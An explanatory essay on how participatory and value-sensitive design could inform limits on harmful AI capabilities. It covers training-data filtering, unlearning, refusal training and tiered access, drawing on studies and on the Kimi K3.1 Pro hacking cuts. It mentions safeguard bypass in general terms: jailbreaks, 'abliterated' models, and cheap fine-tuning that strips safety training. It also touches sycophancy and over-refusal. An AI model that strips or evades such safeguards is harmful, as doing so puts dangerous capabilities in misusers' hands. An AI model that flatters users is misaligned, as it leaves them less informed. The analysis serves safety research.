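# Value-Sensitive and Participatory Design for Limiting Harmful AI Capabilities

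## Two design traditions and the problem they are asked to solve

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can carry out many different tasks, and the same model may draft a contract, write software, summarise a chemistry paper and operate a web browser. Some of these models' capabilities are dangerous, and often the same capabilities make the models useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives two examples: systems that write working code also help criminals write malware, and systems that summarise scientific literature might help someone plan an attack. The practical question is who decides what such a model should be able to do, and by what method. At the moment, the company that builds the model mostly decides, using whatever method it chooses.

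Designers of older technologies have worked on both halves of that question for more than fifty years. Participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, involves the people who will live with a technology in designing it. In the 1990s, the American researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design, a method for bringing human values into technical design from the start. Neither group had anything like a general-purpose AI model in mind.

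### Participatory design

Around 1960, Norwegian unions and employers broadly agreed that industry should follow the democratic principles of the rest of society, and they then ran a joint programme to improve working life. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) describes how the unions later began to work independently. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to study new technology from the workers' side, and the study ran from January 1971 to 1973. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) calls it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. Kristen Nygaard knew the technology well because he had helped create SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language. According to *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996), he also worked with union leaders and members on a national agreement that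 gave unions rights in decisions about the design and introduction of new workplace technology.

Some of this became law. Norway's Working Environment Act, in force since 1977, called on employers to keep workers informed about the systems that plan and perform their work, and it stressed participation in designing them. (Who deserves the credit is unclear. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace the act to the earlier joint programme with employers, while teaching slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace its rules on participation to Nygaard's work with the unions.)

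The Swedish and Danish projects that followed ran into a limit. A strong union could bargain over a computer system, but the vendor had already settled most of what mattered. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) describes UTOPIA, a project that began in 1981 and set out to design an alternative. It joined computer scientists with unions representing some 120,000 printers, typographers and other graphic workers in the five Nordic countries, though only about fifteen people did the work. They wanted a system for laying out newspaper pages that would preserve workers' skills.

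They started with formal system descriptions, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers to discuss, so they built mock-ups. Paper boxes stood in for the mouse and the laser printer, and large paper drawings for the screens, so the workers could show how they would lay out a page without having to explain it. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, a guide to what workers should demand of new technology, which unions used in collective bargaining.

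UTOPIA failed as a product. The supplier ran short of capital after the pilot system, and no newspaper used it regularly. Bjerknes and Bratteteig make the more damaging complaint that the participants were skilled graphic workers, and that the resulting agreements show little influence from the perforator typists, who were women and whose jobs also depended on the new technology. Lundin adds that UTOPIA probably depended on an unusual set of friendly government agencies and state-owned or union-owned companies, which matters to anyone hoping to repeat it at a private AI company.

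Bjerknes and Bratteteig repeat three reasons from 1977 for letting users take part in design: it gives designers better knowledge of the work to build on, it helps users form realistic expectations and resist change less, and members of an organisation have a right to share in decisions that are likely to affect their work. Any sensible employer could accept the first two reasons, but the third is political, and it is why participatory designers in this tradition start by asking who holds power over a design. Participation ranges from giving an opinion to sharing the decision.

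### Value sensitive design

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible computing, and its name to a 1996 magazine article. The method began with the observation that engineers who focus on making a machine reliable and efficient also build moral and social values into it, usually without discussing them. Friedman posed the resulting questions, "What values? Whose values?", in *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a book published soon after the article.

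*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) uses "value" to mean whatever matters to people in how they live, with most weight on moral matters. Examples include privacy, fairness and physical welfare. Value-sensitive design aims to judge systems by these values as well as by reliability and efficiency, and designers pursue this aim through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

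The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders is the part of value-sensitive design that applies best to AI. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006), in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define direct stakeholders as those who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as everyone else affected by its use. The standard example is the computerised medical record, which designers have often built for doctors, hospitals and insurers with too little regard for patients' privacy.

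One of their own studies shows what designers can learn by consulting indirect stakeholders. The researchers put a large screen in an office and showed live video of the plaza outside, to find out whether a digital view of a fountain would do office workers as much good as a window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people walking through the plaza, whose images appeared on the screen without their knowledge, were the indirect ones. The team surveyed 750 of these passersby and interviewed another 30, and found that more women than men were worried about the invasion of privacy, which a study of the office workers alone could not have shown.

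An AI example is an image generator that can turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude. The direct stakeholders are the person typing the request and the company running the service. The person in the photograph is an indirect stakeholder, who may never have used the program but bears nearly all of the harm. User satisfaction scores could be excellent despite that harm. One person can also be both kinds of stakeholder, such as a teenager who uses the generator for homework and is then targeted by a classmate who uses it.

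### Power first or values first

The traditions differ mainly in where they begin. Participatory designers begin with who has power over the design and try to shift some of it to the people who will live with the result. Value sensitive designers begin with which values are at stake, including values that no participant has raised. Friedman and colleagues present this as widening the focus from participation and democracy to all values with moral weight, and from the workplace to homes, schools and public life.

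This widening creates a problem. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* points out that stakeholders may hold racist values, and that designers should keep such values out of the design. That seems right, but someone then has to judge which of the stakeholders' values to include, and that will be the designer unless the project arranges otherwise. Participatory designers have good reason to be uneasy about this.

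Each tradition is strong roughly where the other is weak. Value-sensitive design's analysis of indirect stakeholders would have identified the typists as stakeholders in UTOPIA from the start. But identifying stakeholders does not give them a say in the design, and Friedman and colleagues refer readers to participatory design for ways of evening out power between groups. *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (Borning, Friedman and Kahn, 2004) draws on both traditions for UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city may grow over twenty years. UrbanSim's designers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and also let residents and planners choose the results relevant to their own concerns, such as walkable streets or room for business.

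### How developers build a general-purpose model

To see where either method could apply, readers need a rough picture of how developers make AI models. The stages below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they overlap in practice.

A model of this kind is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between these units. Engineers do not write the model's abilities in by hand.

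Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. They can already influence what the model will be able to do by removing material that contains dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, the network processes the data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that developers have not yet adapted to a purpose.

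Developers use post-training to fit a model to the specification they have in mind. They may train it further on a specialised dataset. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Some developers write a set of principles and have a model grade answers against them, which reduces the amount of human rating needed. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets the specification.

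Developers then turn the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a product may also have a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Deployment means making the product available through a website or to other companies' software. Some developers also release the model's weights for anyone to download.

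Evaluations, which test a model's abilities and behaviour, are hard to interpret. Scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in real work, because the tests leave out many of the complications of real tasks. Tests can also leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not confidently rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon.

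### Why the fit is poor

Both traditions grew up around a known product, a known setting and users whom a researcher could meet. Yngve Sundblad's insider history, *UTOPIA* (2011), places the Scandinavian work in workshops, offices and hospitals. A general-purpose model has no specific setting of this kind.

Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the age of foundation models*, argue that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on what outsiders can achieve. Participants mostly supply knowledge for adjusting a foundation model, a large model that others build upon, and rarely influence what data goes into it or what it is for. Corporate control is one cause, but the ceiling would remain even if companies were willing to share it, because participatory methods depend on a specific context and developers want these models to work in all contexts. It makes sense to ask a nurse what a ward's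 record system should do, but it is much stranger to ask the nurse what a model should do in general, for everyone.

Money is another obstacle, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, who work in the Scandinavian tradition, concede in *Participatory AI* (2025) that no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale. They concentrate on systems that people build on top of foundation models. In one of their cases, Danish high-school students labelled the sentiment in literature such as H.C. Andersen's fairy tales and used the labels to train a model for their own classes. The project gave teachers and students real influence over how that model behaved, but it took time that schools rarely have, and the teacher community has not grown beyond the pilot school. It also gave them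 no say over what the big commercial models can do with a question about pathogens.

Value sensitive designers have a different difficulty, which Friedman and colleagues foresaw in 2006. For some designs, one can probably count every human being as an indirect stakeholder. Their rule of thumb is to prioritize people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. This shortens the list of stakeholders for a browser or an office screen, but a model with a very large public and thousands of uses still has a great many groups left, and someone has to choose among them.

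Dangerous capabilities add another complication, because some users of an AI model that can write malware are the threat. In UTOPIA, the users were the people the designers wanted to protect. A perfectly representative workshop of a model's future users would include some who intend harm, so participation by users alone cannot settle what the model should be unable to do. The people who would be harmed also need a place in the process, although most of them do not yet know that they will be affected.

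The older methods are still useful, but what they have to cover has changed. Both traditions treat technology as sociotechnical, meaning that the design includes the people, organisations and rules around the technology. Friedman and colleagues describe a software company that wanted its staff to share knowledge through a common database without harming anyone's reputation. The design that worked combined a technical feature, anonymous posting, with a management policy on how contributions would count in annual reviews. Limits on AI capabilities are likely to need the same mixture, because a filter does little if the company has no rule about who may switch it off.

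### From a goal to a decision

It helps to break the problem into four steps: a goal, a requirement, an evaluation criterion and a decision. For the image generator, the goal might be that nobody appears in a sexual image they never agreed to. Engineers need something more specific to build towards, so the requirement names a property of the system, such as "the system produces no nude image of an identifiable real person, however the user words the request". The evaluation criterion sets a measurement and a pass mark, for example at most one such image in 10,000 attempts by testers trying hard to get one. Finally, someone with the authority to decide reviews the result and chooses whether to release the product, restrict it, delay it or drop the feature.

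Different people should be heard at each step. Value sensitive designers have done much of the work on turning goals into requirements, partly with a diagram called a values hierarchy. Whoever picks the pass mark is also deciding how many people the product may harm. If users make ten million such attempts in a year, a pass mark of one in 10,000 allows a thousand images.

Participatory designers have learned to be suspicious of the decision stage. Bjerknes and Bratteteig warn that if the organisation is unwilling to carry out what the participants designed, the process becomes "a nice experiment for those who participated". An AI company could consult the public on goals, write careful requirements, run honest tests and still leave the release decision with the same few executives.

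## What makes an AI capability harmful, and the ways to constrain it

The image generator is an easy case, because hardly anyone wants a program that makes fake nudes of real people. Most dangerous capabilities are harder to judge. A model that finds security holes in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it, and it isn't obvious that anyone should take this ability away. Whether they should depends on exactly what the worry is.

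### Capability, disposition, behaviour and impact

People who call a model dangerous often conflate its capabilities, dispositions, behaviour and impact. A capability is what a system can do if someone makes a serious effort to elicit it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a capability roughly as a performance ceiling and distinguishes it from how it shows in actual use. A disposition is what the system tends to do in the situations it normally meets, such as refusing nine out of ten requests for malware. Behaviour is what it did on one occasion, and impact is what happened in the world as a result.

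Testers mostly observe a model's behaviour and have to infer the rest, so they can make mistakes. A tester gets no instructions for growing a pathogen from a model that refuses to give them or from one that doesn't know them. The difference appears when someone tampers with the model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a benchmark that compares models on disposition and on how much practical help they would give a terrorist. The pilot found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are downloadable models that someone has modified to remove their refusals. This changes a model's disposition but leaves most of its capability in place.

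A model can also have a harmful capability without having much impact. Government evaluators ran Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, against a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the US standards agency NIST, the model reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. This shows that the model is capable of the attack, since an attacker can try ten times. It is weak evidence of impact, however, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports runs in which the model researched vulnerabilities competently but did not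 carry that research through to a validated security impact.

The table applies the four terms to two capabilities that have both good and bad uses. The examples are invented.

| | Finding software flaws | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it | The model can change what readers believe or do |
| Disposition | It usually helps people test their own code and usually declines to attack a stranger's server | It usually argues from true claims and usually declines to pose as the reader's friend |
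| Behaviour | On Tuesday it wrote a working exploit for a hospital's mail server | On Tuesday it wrote personal messages about a vaccine to 40,000 people |
| Impact | The hospital repairs the server, or a thief gets in first | More people get vaccinated, or fewer do |

Here, a harmful capability is something an AI system can do that would cause serious harm if used or expressed in realistic conditions. The capabilities in both columns meet this definition. Serious harm can fall short of catastrophe, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic risks and harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Both capabilities are also clearly useful, which makes them "dual use", so calling them harmful doesn't settle whether to remove them.

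Work on software flaws, unlike persuasion, has at least a rough line between defense and attack within the capability itself. Finding a flaw and proposing a repair is mostly defensive, while writing an exploit that gets past a system's protections is closer to an attack (though defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious). In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) want models that write good prose and do not run disinformation campaigns, but both take much the same skill with words. A health campaign differs from manipulation in whether the claims are true, whether readers know who is addressing them, and whether the message exploits a weakness such as grief. Most of those facts are about the setting, so a limit on persuasion has to act mainly on the model's disposition, or on the accounts and advertising systems that carry the messages.

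### Where a constraint can act

Developers can first constrain a harmful capability when they decide what to build. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, suggests that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, narrower systems than with general-purpose AI. Narrower systems give up the uses nobody planned for, which are much of the reason people want a general-purpose model. They can also still cause harm. Dobbe points out that a facial recognition system, which does only one job, may do it perfectly for someone who wants to marginalise a group.

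If developers do want a general model, they can leave dangerous material out of its training data. This also removes some harmless knowledge, because dangerous facts appear in the same documents as ordinary science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filtered out about one document in twelve to remove a fairly small area of biology.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. In one method, circuit breaking, engineers train a small add-on that scrambles the network's internal signals when it processes dangerous text and leaves them unchanged for harmless text. Unlearning costs much less than retraining from scratch, but it is fragile. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (extra training on a small dataset) have been enough to undo existing tamper-resistance methods. Some unlearning methods also damage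 abilities that developers did not mean to change, and developers may overestimate how well a method works.

Training a model to refuse changes what it is disposed to do, not what it knows. Its advantage over removing knowledge is that the model can still answer a nurse's question about overdoses while refusing someone who has announced a plan to poison a person. But the model will sometimes refuse the nurse too. When the weights are public, refusal training can also be undone cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under 200 dollars of computing.

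Filters on inputs and outputs work only when someone hosts the model, because a person running a downloaded copy can leave them off. Rathi and Radford add that even hosted filters can be bypassed with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safeguards and are easy to find. Filters also block innocent requests that look suspicious, and all users lose some privacy because software has to read their conversations.

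Another approach limits who can use a model instead of changing the model itself. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use small teaching models anonymously, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, through a connection that the operator can log and cut off. The top tier would lose the benefits of open weights, which Toh and Jain say include private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. They would keep these benefits for the lower tiers.

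Finally, people can change the setting in which a system works. Dobbe gives the example of aviation, where weather forecasts are sometimes wrong but flying stays safe because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. For software flaws, the equivalent is faster repair and better network monitoring. For persuasion, it might be rules on bulk messaging or on disclosing who paid for a campaign. This kind of constraint takes the least away from the model's users, but it leaves the work to people who didn't build the model, such as the hospital's IT department, and they may not be ready in time.

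### What filtering the training data achieves

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough open test of filtering among these studies. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text on a dangerous subject still lacks knowledge of it even after an attacker obtains the weights. They chose harmless biology related to biological weapons so that they could publish the work.

The filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. Any training document with two or more of these terms went to a second stage, in which a small classifier checked whether the document was really about the dangerous topic. Over 91% of documents never reached the second stage, so the filter used less than 1% of the computing that training did. For most of the training, however, the team dropped every document the word list caught, 8.42%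 of the total, and used the classifier only near the end of training in one version of the model.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on it. So the team removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

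On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not suffer. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but filtering held up much better when the team attacked the models. The team fine-tuned them on the papers the filter had targeted, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, as an ordinary company might do when adapting a model to its needs.

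O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their results. Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run that many can probably run more. They think getting good data is the harder part for an attacker, since the question set and papers they used had cost over $200,000 to put together. The models were also small and weak by commercial standards, and the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail.

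Filtering training data may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford tried to train models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Others had labelled whole documents, but they labelled individual tokens, so a page of useful biology could stay in the training data with only its medical passages hidden. A developer with unfiltered data could have matched their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford also found that a model without medical knowledge was easier to train to refuse medical questions, though they had expected it to be harder.

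*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models trained without any viral proteins. They became much worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but mostly kept their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost ability for under 80 dollars, though the cost rose with model size. The models needed data from the particular family they were to learn about, so controlling that data could help, but the cost of fine-tuning would do little to stop anyone who already has it.

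Filtering training data has worked much better for removing knowledge than for preventing toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Models that had never seen examples of such behavior were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a tendency can form from almost any text. If they are right, filtering is much better suited to limiting a model's knowledge of pathogens than its ability to persuade.

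### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is somewhere between a body of facts and a general skill. In October 2026, Moonshot tried to remove some of it from a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise during this training, and traced the rise to security-related text in the general data and security tasks among the practice problems. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

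Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, so outsiders can see what the cuts did. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts scored 90.5%, the released model 81% and Kimi K3 33.3%. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%.

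The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only a sixth of the 57 or so points that the new training had added to the score. The rest of the gain presumably came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Moonshot had also started with a model that could already do a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues started from scratch.

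The released model is still strong at cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated networks. No other open-weight model had reached that level.

According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was modest. The company did not want open weights to advance the most that any model can do in hacking, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts may have been enough to meet that standard, but the standard is questionable because it sets no fixed limit on an open model's hacking ability as the leading models improve.

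### The argument for limiting capabilities

Why bother with capabilities at all, if a developer can train a model to behave well? The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some capabilities would cause severe harm in the hands of the few people who want to cause it.
2. A model with a very large number of users will reach some of those people, and they will look for ways round its safeguards.
3. Safeguards on behaviour leave the capability inside the model, where a jailbreak or some fine-tuning can bring it out.
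4. Once a model has a capability, developers have no dependable way to remove it.
5. Developers can stop some capabilities from forming in the first place, at a tolerable cost.

So, for those capabilities, developers should act on what the model can do and not rely on its good behaviour.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the capability, and companies set themselves capability thresholds to try to identify where it becomes true. The second is hard to dispute. The third is strong for open weights and weaker for a hosted model, whose operator can watch for misuse, repair a filter or close an account. The fourth is supported by a lot of evidence, including the failures of unlearning described above. The fifth seems right for narrow scientific knowledge, doubtful for hacking and probably wrong for persuasion.

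The most obvious objection to removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that the same knowledge has legitimate uses. Work on viral vectors, one of the topics in the *Deep Ignorance* test, also underlies gene therapy. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A developer that removes such knowledge takes it from everyone, and defenders may miss it more than a well-funded attacker would.

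O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial solution for hosted models. A company could train the model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only for trusted users. This would help established laboratories, but it would do less for a volunteer who maintains obscure software and has no institution to vouch for them. It also doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can supply their own database.

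A second objection is that a model can later pick up what its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions that an outsider could easily answer with the summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such information, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. Many current models routinely search the web, so giving a model such text is close to ordinary use.

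O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it too, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about a single fact on a single page, but it is less convincing when the information is scattered across hundreds of papers that the person could not understand, since reading and explaining papers is the sort of work people use these models for. Search access doesn't make filtering pointless, but a filtered model with a browser is a different system from the one the developer tested.

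If one company leaves out a capability and a rival does not, attackers can use the rival's model. DeepSeek's open model already beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in July that AISI estimated the best open models trailed closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The later AISI tests suggest that this gap has roughly held. If its rivals carry on as before, a closed company that leaves out a hacking capability can therefore expect to delay attackers' access to it by months.

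A delay of a few months is useful when people use it to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed company's protections, and a software maintainer can repair many flaws in half a year. The delay is much less useful for a capability that society cannot prepare for so quickly, and one company's restraint must then be accompanied by an agreement or a law.

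### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Dobbe's more basic objection would hold even if filtering worked perfectly and every company did it. In system safety, the engineering discipline Dobbe draws on, safety is a property of a whole system, including its software, operators, procedures and surroundings. A component is reliable if it does what its specification asks. That isn't enough for safety, since the facial recognition system is reliable but dangerous. Nor is it always necessary, since the flight is safe despite the unreliable weather forecast. On this view, a developer who calls a model safe because it no longer produces certain outputs is only making a claim about its reliability.

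Dobbe also thinks general-purpose AI makes the problem worse, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Physical materials limit what a mechanical engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so companies keep adding functions and then patch the problems with more software. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose work Dobbe follows, says software causes the worst problems when its purpose and limits are unclear to everyone involved. A company that sells one model for thousands of uses is not in close contact with the people who know what a hospital ward or a control room needs.

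Much of this is right, and it fits what happened when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a page of text, which changed the system without changing the weights. The *Deep Ignorance* results therefore don't show that every product built on such a model is safe.

Limits on the model may still be useful. Leveson's own definition of system safety includes eliminating hazards as well as controlling them, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is an attempt to eliminate a hazard. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that defining AI safety by the methods of safety engineering shuts out other work that also reduces harm, and that it would be better to judge each effort by how much harm it prevents.

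Open weights make the reply stronger. Dobbe's approach requires someone to design the whole system, including its operators and rules. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can do that, but nobody can do it for a model that strangers have downloaded. Toh and Jain note that the developer can no longer monitor those copies, limit their use, withdraw access or update the safeguards. Gaps in what the model learned are among the few protections that remain in every copy, though 80 dollars and the right data may be enough to fill them. Dobbe's advice to build something simpler makes good sense for a hospital or an air traffic control centre, but it comes too late for the general-purpose models already on people's own machines.

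## Human flourishing as a design goal

Every constraint described so far restricts a model or its users. A developer who applied all of them perfectly would still have to decide what the model should do for people. "Human flourishing" has become a popular answer, even among people who agree on little else. *AI, Human Flourishing, and the American Common Good* (Thayer, 2026) quotes an executive order that makes it American policy to dominate AI "in order to promote human flourishing". *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) uses the same idea to argue that companies should stop making companion chatbots. Because the term can support such different aims, engineers need a definition before they can design for it.

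### Two accounts of a good life

VanderWeele and Teubner say that a person flourishes to the extent that their whole life is going well, including their surroundings, and that nobody ever flourishes completely. They divide flourishing into happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They value the first five for their own sake, and financial security because it helps people attain the others. Researchers measure all six by asking people twelve questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *Flourishing as a Pathway to Well-Being in Obesity Care*, one character question is whether people can always give up some happiness now for more later, and one financial question is how often they worry about monthly bills.

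VanderWeele and Teubner don't claim that the list is complete, and other lists differ. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* describes another Harvard project with six dimensions, which include the planet, the community and spiritual life but have no separate heading for character. The choice of list affects how a product is judged. A model's electricity use, for example, would count against it on Teubner's list but would hardly matter in the twelve questions.

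MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,025 Americans, of whom 79% said AI had been a positive influence on their lives overall and about 4% said it had been a negative one. This result counts against the view that AI is already making most people's lives worse. But asking people also has limits, because they can only report the effects they notice, and they judge those effects against what they have come to expect.

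Expectations are central to the economist Amartya Sen's case for the capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum then developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), Sen found that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, so that a small improvement satisfies them. Sen therefore asks what people are really able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. (These are unrelated to the capabilities of an AI system.) A citizen may have every legal right to vote and still lack the capability to vote, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no car. Her cousin who lives beside the polling station and stays at home has the capability but doesn't use it.

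It also matters which options people can combine. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after the children properly, but not both.

Nussbaum lists ten human capabilities that everyone should have to at least some minimum level. They are a life of normal length, health, bodily integrity, the use of one's senses and mind, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, respectful relationships, concern for other species, play, and control over one's surroundings. Both Sen and Nussbaum judge a society mainly by what it makes possible for people, and let people choose which possibilities to take up. A designer who follows them would want a lonely user to have real chances to make friends, but would not treat every evening spent alone as a failure of the product.

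### Why the same tool helps some people more than others

What a person can do with something they own depends on what Sen calls conversion factors. A bicycle gives little mobility to someone who never learned to ride (a personal factor), to a woman in a place where women aren't allowed to cycle (a social factor), or to anyone in a town without decent roads (an environmental factor).

Suppose a health service gives two depressed people the same free therapy chatbot. One writes easily, has her own room, and has friends who talk openly about their moods. The other finds it hard to put feelings into words, shares a phone with a brother, and comes from a family that regards depression as weakness. Only the first person has gained much real freedom to get better. An average satisfaction score could hide this difference, particularly if the second person soon stops using the chatbot and never fills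 in the survey.

In 2020, Jacobs built these ideas into value sensitive design, partly to give designers grounds for choosing among stakeholders' values, and called the result capability sensitive design. Jacobs wants designers to declare their standard at the start, and proposes Nussbaum's ten human capabilities as that standard. Designers choose the relevant capabilities together with stakeholders, work out which conversion factors affect each group, and build prototypes to test with those groups. If a design is meant for everyone but leaves some group below the threshold, Jacobs treats that as a sign of possible injustice as well as bad engineering. A town hall with steps at the door fails wheelchair users in this way, because it keeps them out of the place where people make political decisions.

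Jacobs's worked example is also a therapy chatbot. Respectful relationships are one of the relevant human capabilities, and many people with mental health problems have nobody to confide in, so the chatbot should offer confidential conversations. Jacobs therefore requires the system to encrypt conversations so that only the user can read them. Health is another relevant capability, and it is a reason for professionals to monitor conversations in case of a crisis. Jacobs looks for designs that reach the threshold for both capabilities, such as encrypted chats with a panic button that summons a human.

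The example is hypothetical, and Jacobs says that the method's value still has to be tested in practice. The encryption requirement is also harder to meet now, since large models mostly run on a company's servers, which have to read a message to answer it. The more lasting contribution is probably the practice of asking what might keep each group from benefiting from the product.

### The argument of *Positive Alignment*

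Jacobs wrote about one product with one purpose. In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues make a similar case for general-purpose models. The sixteen researchers work at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, but wrote for themselves and not for their employers. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The researchers call most current work on it "negative alignment" because it aims to prevent harm, and they argue that developers also need to aim directly at flourishing.

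Laukkonen and colleagues begin by claiming that a system can pass every harm check and still make its users' lives worse. For example, a study assistant might never insult anyone or explain how to make a weapon, but do a student's homework every night for three years. Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they keep the student from learning. The claim seems right about today's checks, most of which look at one exchange at a time, but less obviously right about every possible check. Laukkonen and colleagues' main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and they acknowledge that safety researchers increasingly work on it. A developer could also add "the student learns less over a year" to the list of harms. They call this approach whack-a-mole, because developers often add a harm to the list only after it has hurt someone.

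They then argue that asking users what they like won't close the gap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on such preferences, and people may prefer flattery over truth, or a quick answer over understanding the subject. This is hard to dispute, since the student with the homework assistant would probably rate it highly.

They also reject the idea that harm prevention is neutral. If a model refuses to help build a bomb but helps make a factory farm more efficient, its design reflects a view about animals, whether or not anyone at the company discussed it. This doesn't show that flourishing is the right target, but it answers critics who say developers should stay out of ethics altogether, because their design decisions already involve ethics.

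Laukkonen and colleagues expect that, as AI systems act in more and more settings, nobody will be able to list every harm in advance, and that a system with a positive aim would cope better where no rule applies. It may, but it might also find new ways to raise whatever score stood for the aim in training. They themselves warn that a system that optimises for a single stand-in, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the good life it is supposed to serve.

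Finally, the conclusion holds only if someone can define flourishing specifically enough to train and test for it. Such tests are only beginning to appear. One promising idea is to count an AI tutor as successful only if the user finishes the task and gets better at doing it alone. The homework assistant would fail that test, even though no current list of prohibited content covers what it does.

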